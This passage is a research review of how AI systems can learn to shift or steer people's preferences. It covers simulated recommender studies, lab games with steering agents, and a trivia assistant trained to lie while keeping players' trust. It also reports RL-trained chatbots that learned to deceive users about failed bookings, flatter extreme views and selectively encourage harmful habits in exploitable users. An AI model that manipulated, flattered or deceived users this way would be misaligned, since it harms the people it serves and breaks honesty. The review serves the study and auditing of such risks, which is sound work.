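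A rough calculation shows why this gets more clicks. Suppose each right-wing item raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by 10% of its current value (the figure is only for illustration). Thirty left-wing items would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing items first would get only 0.7 clicks but would raise the chance to the 75% limit, so the remaining 23 left-wing items would get about 17, for a total of about 18. A myopic recommender would never show the right-wing items, because each has a 10% chance of a click now, compared with 40% for a left-wing item.

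Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude policy that earned similar rewards without learning to tamper. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. This policy still polarised its users somewhat by accident, because about three of its ten random picks came from the opposing side.

### Predicting the shift before anyone is exposed to it

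In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a company could detect such a policy before releasing it. They trained a neural network on records of what past recommenders had offered and what users had picked. The network uses a person's history to estimate their current preferences and predict their next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulated the user's choice from its first offer, added that choice to the history, and repeated the process with its next offer.

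To judge the forecast, they listed "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust and treated large departures from them as suspect, rather than defining bad changes. One safe shift is no change. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximated by showing users random items.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Preferences started near 130 degrees, but users with preferences near 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward 270. The researchers used 7,500 of 10,000 ten-step histories to train the network and the rest to check its predictions. The table gives the total appeal of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences: the ones they had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have had if they had been shown random items.

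| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but with items that users would have found slightly unappealing before their preferences shifted. Penalizing it for departing from the safe preference shifts mostly fixed this, but reduced engagement by about 30%. The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less.

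Those figures come from training and scoring with full access to the simulated users' real rules. A company would have only the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on that model, it still ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one. But it greatly overestimated the unpenalised version, which a company would most need to catch, putting the sum of its three scores at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised version was much closer, at 15.15 compared with a true sum of 15.52.

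The learned network is a simple cognitive model, and an operator could use it for steering by replacing the penalty with a reward for reaching a chosen preference. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) explored such deliberate steering by training recommenders with incentives to shift simulated users' political beliefs. Sparr stresses that the thesis doesn't show that such steering is happening, or that it was possible with the user models of the time.

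These simulations don't test whether private languages are useful. The simulated users start with different preferences, but content changes those preferences by broadly the same rule for every user. The recommender therefore only needs to learn a user's current preferences, and doesn't have to learn how that user's mind works.

### Language models that learn whom to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), users do differ in how they respond. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected conversations and trained the chatbot towards those with good ratings and away from those with bad ones. The conversations covered therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

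The chatbot started as a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, agreeing with extreme political views, and leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices.

In the therapy-like talks, Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable, meaning that they gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging a harmful habit, while the rest gave it bad ratings for that. Background text described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage the habit in those users and give everybody else appropriate advice. It still did so when the text didn't call anybody gullible, as long as something in the text distinguished the groups. This chatbot scored no differently from the original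 on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

The chatbot read something like a stated profile from the conversation, and learned from many users which profiles went with which responses. It did not fit a model to one person over time. It also didn't need a long horizon, since each conversation lasted only one or two turns. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm.

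The therapy case is more exploitation than steering, because these users already wanted to hear that their habit was fine. The advice case is closer to steering, because those users were undecided and the trained chatbot made them much more likely to take the harmful action. In the simulation, taking that action led to better ratings afterwards.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot began talking users out of travelling instead of lying about failed bookings.

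### User feedback in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behaviour, along with other changes. People who tried the update before release had liked it. So real ratings can push a chatbot towards telling people what they want to hear, though OpenAI did not measure whether anybody's beliefs changed.

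Other developers have found such signals useful but flawed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used "Love" reactions, which correlated with users coming back. Across ten updates, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95, but the paper warns that a system trained on them alone would put too much weight on a positive tone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) did not train its chatbots directly on user signals, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. It kept the signals as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

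El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each message, and the models learned from the version the majority preferred. The trained models usually won more comparisons, but harmful content such as misrepresentation or disinformation increased in 18 of 20 measurements. In one model's social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell, so posts can become more popular without becoming more deceptive in this way.

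El and Zou also checked one result with real people. A trained model's product descriptions beat the original model's in 55.9% of simulated comparisons, and human participants preferred them in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience closely predicted the average human preference in this test. But the training rewarded whatever the majority liked, so it produced a better generic message and required no knowledge of any individual buyer.

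### Users who change because the modeller made them

One objection is that simulated users become polarised because somebody wrote a rule that polarises them. Kasirzadeh and Evans's results illustrate this, since their rule doesn't affect centrists and the recommender gave centrists what they liked. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive.

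The result also depends on the size of the effect in the rule. In the calculation above, each right-wing item raised the chance of a left-wing click by 10%. If it raised the chance by less than about 2.6%, showing even one such item would lose more clicks than it gained over the 30 recommendations, and the best policy would never polarise the strong-left user. Experiments on real feeds would be needed to tell whether the effect in real people is above or below such a threshold.

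Different assumptions about users can reverse the result. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who engage less when recommendations pull them away from their own views. Under certain conditions, the recommender in that model has no direct long-run effect on their opinions.

Newer simulations often use language models as the users, so changes in taste needn't come from a formula. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres higher, especially after 20 pages of recommendations. But the researchers still decide how preferences can change. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), for example, gives each user a profile, a memory and a regular "reflection" step that updates the user's preferences. A language model may also be repeating what people have written about the effects of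 exposure, instead of responding as a person would.

The best reply to the objection is that these simulations are meant to show what the training objective can lead to, rather than how real people behave. If users can change in a way that earns more reward, ordinary training can find and cause that change, even though nobody asked for it. A designer might otherwise assume that a system rewarded for clicks will only learn what people like. Williams and colleagues add that their result requires only a few users to be exploitable. The reply is sound, but the simulations don't show how much real people would change, and a real recommender would have to detect that change in much noisier data.

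### Which changes are objectionable

Suppose the commuter opposes the congestion charge in January, the news app changes her mind, and in June she is glad it did. In January, she would have called this manipulation. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight standards for such cases and finds problems with all of them. If the change is judged by her final view, any successful conversion is acceptable, including Bob's. Judging it by her initial view would make the system resist changes she might have good reason to make. A therapy chatbot built on this standard would keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts a patient endorsed on the first day.

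The most cautious of the eight standards allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that this standard would often recommend inaction in real settings too, and that systems in everyday use can't avoid influencing their users.

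Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also criticise the "natural" baseline. They consider random items a poor stand-in for natural change, and point out that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. They argue that a system has to know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. For example, someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but want to like them. People also care how they change. The commuter might be happy to change her mind by reading about traffic, but not by being shown items selected for a purpose she doesn't know.

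Ashton and Franklin therefore propose asking for consent before showing content that is likely to change someone, much as film ratings warn viewers. The app could tell the commuter that a series of articles tends to make similar readers more favourable to the charge, and ask whether she wants it. To warn her accurately, the app would need to predict how the articles would affect her, which an agent would also need to do to steer her. Ashton and Franklin also note that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first, and then get consent for everything else.

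Kanwal and Tran include a similar test, "reflective endorsement", based on whether people would approve of the whole process after it has changed them. Bob the believer would approve, so the test isn't enough on its own, and they combine it with other constraints, such as limits on how far a system may shift someone's beliefs. Asking the commuter in January would avoid Bob's problem, but she would have to answer without knowing what she might learn by June.

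## Laboratory games in which a model of the player steers the player's choices

Simulated users change however their designers decide. A stricter test is to fit a model to real people's behaviour, train an agent on that model, and see whether the agent can steer new people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) did this with three simple online games.

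Their method has three steps. First, they recorded people playing a game in which nobody was trying to steer them, and fitted a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and summarizes what it has processed in a list of numbers, called its state. After each choice and its outcome, the network updates this state and uses it to calculate a probability for each possible next choice. The networks were tiny, with states of 3 to 10 numbers.

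Second, they froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train another system, the agent, against it. The agent controlled part of the game, such as which button gave a reward, and was itself rewarded when the simulated player behaved as the researchers wanted. Training on people would have been far too slow, because the agent for the first game needed hundreds of thousands of training steps.

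Third, new people played against the trained agent. The network no longer made choices and only tracked the new player's, so that the agent could use the network's updated state to decide what to do next.

### The two-button game

In the first game, a player chooses between two buttons 100 times. After each press they see a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each press, the agent decides whether each button will pay on that turn. Over the whole game it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button, so it can't just put more rewards on the target button.

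Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to 484 earlier players and ran the trained agent on 157 new ones. The new players chose the target button 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The simulated player had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so real people were somewhat harder to steer.

The agent exploits the fact that players see only the outcome of the button they press. It puts rewards on the target button when the player is likely to press it, and on the other button when the player is unlikely to press that one. If the agent could place all 50 rewards, 25 on each button, at moments when the player had a 90% chance of pressing the target, the player would on average find 22.5 of the target's rewards and only 2.5 of the other button's. The target would seem to have nine times as many rewards as the other button.

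The agent often begins by rewarding the target button several times in a row. Once the player has settled on the target, the agent rewards it less often to save rewards, and uses up the other button's rewards by assigning them while the player is pressing the target. If the player strays, the agent rewards the target more often for a few turns. One simulated player tended to try the other button once and go straight back if it got no reward. The agent assigned a reward to the other button just after each of these failed tries.

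Every outcome the player sees is genuine. A news app could do something similar under a rule that it must publish 25 articles for the congestion charge and 25 against. It could publish the articles against the charge on mornings when the commuter rarely opens the app, and a regulator who counted the articles would still find 25 on each side.

This is a closed loop, since each choice affects what the agent does next. But the network uses the same fitted parameters for every player, rather than estimating a separate set for each one, as it would to learn a private language. Only its internal state is specific to the person, and that state can capture some habits, such as switching back after a failed try. The 70% therefore comes from a model of how people in general respond, combined with a record of one person's game.

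### Mistakes and trust

The second game tests response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. Over 350 turns, players press the space bar when they see a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The agent decides when the rare shapes appear but must keep them to a tenth of the turns.

Here the agent ran open-loop, meaning it received no information about how the current player was doing. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on a network fitted to 770 people and tested it on 139 others, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for players who saw the rare shapes at random times. The agent put more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people make more mistakes, but still spread them out, because a cluster at the end would probably have put players on their guard. The extra 2.2 errors came from better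 timing for people in general, so the schedule resembles a generic message in that it wasn't adapted to the individual.

In the third game, also a closed loop, the player and the agent exchange money for ten rounds. Each round, the player gets 20 units and can invest any part of them. The agent receives triple the investment and decides how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to data from 232 people and trained two agents, one to earn as much as possible and one to make the two sides' total earnings equal.

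The profit-seeking agent played 209 people. It made high repayments at first to win their trust, then cut the repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The same method, given the goal of fairness, produced an agent that played 155 people. This fair agent earned significantly less than the profit-seeking one and left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings. If a player invested 10 units, for example, the fair agent would return about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each side with 20.

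Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used the same three steps to get people to cooperate. In their game, an agent divides money from a common pool among four players, who each decide how much to give back. Returned money grows by 40%, but the pool runs out if players keep too much. Players under the trained agent took home about 150% more than players under the best of three simple rules, one that divided money in proportion to what each player had last returned. Of the agent's games, 65% lasted all 40 rounds, and in 55% of those, all four players were still active at the end. Under that rule, no game ended with all four active.

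Koster and colleagues then studied the agent's behavior and wrote a simple rule to imitate it, which worked equally well on new players. They had needed a model of human players to find the strategy, but could carry it out without the trained agent.

### The cost of a wrong model

The two-button game comes from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, who first tried it on simulated players. Their player used Q-learning, in which it keeps an estimate Q of how well each button pays. After each press it updates the estimate for that button:

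new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The reward is 1 or 0, and α determines how quickly the player learns. If α is 0.2 and a button's estimate is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.6 after a reward and falls to 0.4 after no reward. The player usually presses the button with the higher estimate.

There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance, so a designer needs a method for choosing one. Dan and Loewenstein compared schedules optimised for the correct model, schedules optimised for a rival model called CATIE, and a naive schedule based on the idea that first impressions count. The naive schedule put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other button's at the end. The table shows how often the simulated player chose the target.

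| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Adjusted after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong model | 53% | 52% |
| First impressions, no model | 55% | not tested |

The fixed schedule built on the wrong model did slightly worse than the naive one. Adjusting after each choice helped only when the model was right, which widened the gap between the right and wrong models from 11 points to 18.

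Dezfouli and colleagues found a similar drop in performance when they swapped their agents. The agent trained on human data got a simulated Q-learning player to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the agent trained on Q-learning got the network fitted to humans to choose it 58.1% of the time. When the agents and players were matched, the figures were between 73% and 77%. They did not test the mismatched agent on real people.

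Basic Q-learning is probably not the right model of people. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* covers 617,871 choices by 862 people in a game with four options. Recurrent networks, and hybrids of networks and psychological models, explained variation in those choices that basic reinforcement-learning models did not.

A flexible network's predictions could be badly wrong, though, in situations that no recorded player ever faced. An agent may find such situations because it looks for ones in which the simulated player is easy to steer. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. It also affects *mini-psych-agent* (2026), which uses recurrent networks as stand-ins for people in a wide range of psychological tasks and depends on the networks staying accurate for sequences rarely or never seen in the human data.

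The same risk applies to tailored content. An agent that misjudges how the commuter responds might send her an article that persuades her less than the generic one would.

### Quantitative models against psychological intuition

Dan and Loewenstein also announced the Choice Engineering Competition, which used the two-button game to compare two ways of influencing people. "Choice engineers" would design their schedules with a quantitative model, and "choice architects" would rely on psychological principles or common sense. Entrants could submit a static schedule, fixed in advance, or a dynamic one that responded to each player's choices. The organisers supplied data from 400 earlier players to help entrants fit their models.

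The competition's organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online, assigning each person to one schedule. As results came in, they assigned more players to the schedules that were doing best. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that the engineering approach was the most successful.

Yet Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, reported that their entry, which used no quantitative model of choice, beat every other schedule in the competition. The two claims probably concern different tracks. An earlier paper by the organisers covered only static schedules, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' entry was dynamic. If so, quantitative models did best when every player got the same schedule, and a psychological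 idea did best when the schedule could respond to the player.

The algorithm is based on the idea that people like regular patterns and dislike seeing them broken. At first, every second press of the target button earns a reward. Later a reward takes three presses, then four, then five, so the player always has a slightly new pattern to work out. If the player tries the other button, the pattern stops, and it resumes only when the player commits to the target again. The algorithm assigns rewards to the other button on turns when the target also has a reward and the player is expected to press the target. It places any leftover rewards at the end of the game.

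Two nearly identical versions got players to choose the target 70.4% and 69.2% of the time, or 69.8% across all 262 players. Favoring the target brought these players no extra rewards. They averaged about 25, the same as random pressing would give, while those who split their presses fairly evenly between the buttons earned 28.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared both versions with the static schedule SS01. One version beat it by 3 to 8 percentage points and the other by 2 to 7 (95% confidence intervals), so SS01 scored about 65%. SS01 was probably among the strongest static entries, because the reported statistics imply that about 600 people played it.

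A schedule that was the same for everybody moved choices from 50% to about 65%, and by a rough estimate, responding to each player's choices added another 5 points. The hand-written rule did this as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' trained agent, which reached 70% under the same reward limits. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments used different groups of players and nobody has run the two methods side by side. But it gives no sign that the agent needed a fitted model of the player to do well.

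A model of each individual might do better, because players varied a lot. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 SD, which implies that players' shares of target presses had an SD of about 17 percentage points. (That SD measures how much steered players differ from each other, so the 1.16 isn't comparable with effects on attitudes reported in SDs.) If each press independently had a 70% chance of hitting the target, luck alone would produce an SD of only about 5 points.

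Still, a player's presses aren't independent of each other. A player who happens to find a few early rewards on the target presses it more, and so finds more of its rewards later. Two identical players could therefore end up pressing the target at very different rates. Researchers would have to test the same people again on another day to find out whether some are reliably easier to steer.

### Players who respond to being steered

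People may also change how they respond once an agent starts to steer them. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied this with a game in which a player moves a mouse or finger to make an on-screen bar as short as possible. The bar's height depends on the position of the mouse or finger and on a hidden number that a machine chooses. The machine has its own goal, which partly conflicts with the player's.

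In one experiment with 20 people, the machine estimated how the player responded to its moves, then adopted the rule that would work best for it given that estimate. The players adapted to the new rule, so the machine estimated again, and the process repeated. The outcome shifted in the players' favour and against the machine.

In another experiment, with 20 different people, the machine tried two slightly different rules, measured which gave it better results, and adjusted its rule in that direction, without estimating how the player would respond. By the end, its results were statistically indistinguishable from the best it could get. The players still chose well given the bar they saw, but the machine had changed which choices were good for them.

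So an agent can steer people closely without a model of them, and a model of someone's current responses can even backfire if those responses change. But the machine could repeat its trials quickly and measure each result exactly. A news app that gets one poll answer a day would learn much more slowly this way.

An agent might also learn from existing records how people adapt. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on records of people playing with each other. None of the records contained an example of successful influence, but the agents still learned to steer people towards better performance. An agent that also modelled the player's behaviour could influence the player's underlying strategy as well as individual moves, and could adapt when that strategy changed.

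*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI assistant that had to lie to players of a trivia game without losing their trust. The study put 75 students into 25 teams of three, each with an assistant. In every round, the players discussed their answers and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The assistant had a fixed accuracy of 75% for the first 10 rounds, then tried to lower the team's score in the remaining 15. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the player who had been most accurate so far.

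The assistant decided when to lie using one of two models of how players allocate influence. One was a formula from psychology, in which trust depends on how many right and wrong answers a player has seen. The other was a small neural network, which predicted the players' allocations better. The network-based assistant significantly reduced its teams' scores (p < 0.01). The formula-based assistant also lowered scores, but not significantly (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two assistants was significant (p < 0.05).

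This is some evidence that predicting people better helps in steering them. But the assistants also differed in how far ahead they planned and what they tried to maximise, and each had only 12 or 13 teams. In the 2026 version of the study, Musaffar and colleagues report that the psychological model's predictions were nearly as accurate as the network's.

The players grew suspicious as the assistant's mistakes accumulated and gave its answers fewer points, but only after it had done significant harm. They could catch the mistakes because the game showed them the correct answer after every round, whereas the commuter gets no correction after reading a misleading article about the charge.

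### Detecting a schedule built to steer

An auditor can't rely on counting rewards, since both buttons in the two-button game have the same number of them. In *Attractor Inversion*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, George, Iyer and colleagues propose looking for changes in the user's behaviour instead. They fit a recurrent network with only four internal numbers to a record of someone's choices, then calculate where that person's preference for a button would settle if they kept pressing it and were never rewarded.

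In the two-button game, this resting point was −0.24 in normal play and +1.11 under a steering agent, measured in log-odds, where zero means no preference. If positive values mean a preference for the button being pressed, someone who kept pressing one button without reward would end up choosing it about 44% of the time normally, but about 75% after steering. This would fit the tactics described above, because players who get used to waiting for the target's next reward have less reason to leave when it gives none. George and colleagues found a similar reversal in the response-inhibition game. They propose an audit that calculates each user's resting point and flags any that drift outside the normal range.

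They also report that a person's behaviour before steering predicts their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60, and that 36% of people resisted. This would matter for private languages because an agent could use that earlier behaviour to pick its targets.

However, the correlation may be less informative than it looks. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, as its units suggest, people who started low have more room to rise. The reported slope is −0.86, and it would be −1 if people's final positions were unrelated to their starting points. So the result may largely show that steered players end up in similar places. It would be better to test whether the early measurement predicts the final position.

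The audit would also need a detailed record of each user's choices and rewards, and a reference group of unsteered users. Such a group could be hard to find on a platform where a recommender chooses items for everyone.

### From buttons to articles

In the two-button game, a player's only evidence about the buttons is what the agent lets them find. But the commuter can also learn about the congestion charge from colleagues, other news outlets and her own bank statement, so she can still work out what it would cost her even if the app withholds the articles about cost.

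The games are also short. The agent gets 100 responses in one sitting, while the news app's daily poll would take more than three months to collect that many. Nobody checked whether the steered players still preferred the target button the next day. Musaffar and colleagues warn that people may behave differently over longer periods, and that their method needs immediate, clear feedback on who was right.

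Players start with no reason to prefer the left or right button, and a wrong choice costs them a cent. The commuter, by contrast, may have argued about the charge for years and would have to pay it. The games don't show whether an agent could overcome a view like hers.

Finally, researchers recorded players' choices but not their beliefs. Someone who pressed the target 70 times may have thought it brought more reward, enjoyed following the pattern, or wanted to feel in control. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such explanations, and suggest asking players how confident they are about when rewards will come. To change the commuter's mind about the charge, an app would have to do more than build a habit of tapping on articles that support it.

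Effects outside the laboratory could be much smaller. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, in which the average effect was 0.04 SD after correcting for the tendency to publish only successful studies. The closest real counterparts to these games are probably apps that hand out points, discounts or likes, because they control the rewards and record the response to each one.

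## How closely a particular person can be modelled

The models in those games predicted which button a player would press next. But an agent trying to change the commuter's mind about the congestion charge needs a model of a person with a job, a history and opinions. Researchers have recently built such models of real people from interviews, questionnaires and records of their choices.

A model of the commuter might predict her answers to questions, such as whether she trusts the city council. It might predict her choices in a task, such as which of two bets she takes. Or it might predict how her views will change after she sees a particular item, such as an article about faster buses.

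Steering requires predicting how content will change a person's answers, and a model can predict the answers accurately without being any good at predicting the change. If an article moves most readers by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale, repeating each reader's answer from the day before predicts most of their new answers to within 5 points. But these predictions contain no information about which readers the article moves.

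### Predicting answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes language-model copies of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They played five economic games for real money, took part in five experiments, and repeated all these measures two weeks later.

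To simulate a person, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 what the person had said and told it to answer as that person would. The researchers withheld the questions being tested and removed test questions that overlapped with the rest of the material. The table shows how often each method's answers to the attitude survey matched the person's own.

| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
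| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Copy based on demographics | 60.4% |
| Copy based on the interview | 69.4% |
| Copy based on the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with interview and survey | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics improved on the best single guess for everybody by only about one percentage point, while the interview and survey added another 12. Those 12 points close about two thirds of the gap between the demographic copies and people's own consistency. This is good evidence that detailed knowledge of a person helps predict their opinions.

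Researchers often divide a copy's accuracy by the person's own retest accuracy, a method that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. Claude's best copies scored 92% by this measure, but giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%. The ratio therefore means little without a simple baseline for comparison.

Some of the gain also came from looking up answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one test question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. A real agent could search the commuter's messages in the same way, but it would have less to go on for subjects she had never mentioned.

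A larger set of tests used less familiar material. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, which researchers use to build copies of those people called "digital twins". In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, including willingness to share an article and interest in a job.

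On a seven-point scale, the twins' typical error would be about 1.5 points. Twins given only a person's demographics did equally well, and a language model given no information about the person was off by about 1.6. Random answers would be off by 2.2.

Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. This correlation averaged 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for the demographic twins and 0.08 for the model with no personal information. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The correlations were even lower for political questions, so a twin would be less useful to an agent that wants to steer the commuter's politics.

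The gap between the two projects may be partly due to the language models they used. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, but they also tried newer models and never got an average correlation above 0.23. The difference in questions probably matters more, because someone's views on religion and family help to predict their other social attitudes but may reveal little about their reaction to an algorithm that screens job applicants.

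### How good averages can hide bad individual predictions

Suppose an operator randomly reassigns the answers of a thousand digital twins among the thousand people they model. The average and spread of the answers stay the same. If the operator shuffles only within each group of an experiment, the difference between the groups also stays the same. But each person now has somebody else's answer, so the predictions carry no information about individuals.

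Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use this argument to explain their results from 12 classic experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data. One experiment tested whether people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The wording shifted people's responses by 0.76 SD and their twins' by 0.94 SD, so the twins seem to reproduce this framing effect fairly well. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's response and their twin's was only 0.003.

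The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, and only two exceeded 0.10. Wang and colleagues then tried an easier case, in which Democrats and Republicans estimated how negatively the other party viewed them, so party membership was directly relevant. The best of six language models reached an average correlation of 0.22.

The size of a model's typical error can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the model can tell people apart. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, and full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins identify who feels less in control. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tried to infer personality from people's own writing, likewise warns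 that a low average error isn't evidence that a model can predict individuals. Many of the models it tested gave predictions close to what is typical of people in general.

A company that buys a panel of digital twins may therefore be buying a way to test generic messages. That could be valuable to the news app's operator, but it wouldn't show which article to send to the commuter.

### Predicting choices

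The interviews that helped Park and colleagues predict people's opinions didn't help them predict behaviour in economic games, in which people decided how much money to share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies based on the interview and survey were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for copies based on demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. When people played the games again, their own choices differed by 0.21, so a better model could have been more accurate. What people say about themselves may not reveal how they act when money is at stake.

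Another approach is to model people's choices directly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model on transcripts of psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants. Centaur predicts a new participant's next choice from their earlier ones, and it did this better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) agrees that Centaur predicts well but finds that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from people's. When Centaur predicts a real person's choices, each prediction is based on what that person actually did up to that point, but when it simulates somebody, each choice is based only on its own earlier ones, so its errors can build up. An agent that plans ten articles ahead would depend on this kind of simulation.

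*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether Centaur's success shows how people think. In a standard test of planning, some people work out where each first move leads, while others repeat whichever move was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces this mixture without an explicit mechanism for working out where a move leads. An agent wouldn't need a model with the right mechanism if its predictions were accurate, but Centaur, like Dezfouli and colleagues' networks, could fail in unfamiliar situations.

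Later tests of similar models had mixed results. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, included Minitaur, a smaller model trained on the same collection of experiments as Centaur. Minitaur beat random guessing in seven of nine tests of predicting people's responses, but a baseline made for the particular task beat it in eight of the nine. (Some of those baselines had the advantage of being fitted to the same people.)

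In one card game, players have to notice when the sorting rule changes. Minitaur assigned their actual choices a probability of about 26%, compared with 25% for guessing and 43% for the baseline. In a game about exploring uncertain options, Minitaur reached 66%, but a simple learning model fitted to only 25 people reached 67%.

Hou also found that the open model with the best results in the card game predicted human players less accurately than guessing would. A more capable AI system therefore won't necessarily model the commuter better.

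In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used data from 208,021 people and found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting human behaviour. The loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in one 2024 generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.16 in a newer one.

They also gave the models personal details, such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire answers. This changed the predictions by at most 0.02 SD, perhaps because the transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices, which may have left little for the details to add. Centaur outperformed ordinary models on new tasks by an average of 0.28 SD, so training on human behaviour can help even where personal details don't.

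But when Peng and colleagues built their twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. *BehaviorBench* (2026) similarly found that the leading general-purpose models predicted individuals well, while models trained on behaviour matched the spread of responses in a population well.

### Estimating personal parameters from behaviour

A twin doesn't contain a number for how forgetful the commuter is or how much she dislikes being lectured. Other researchers estimate such numbers directly, which is closer to what Bagley and Khoshnan propose.

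In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent psychological models, design online experiments to tell the models apart, recruit participants and analyse the results. In one project, participants saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. The agents picked the pairs by expected information gain, the measure in Bagley and Khoshnan's theory.

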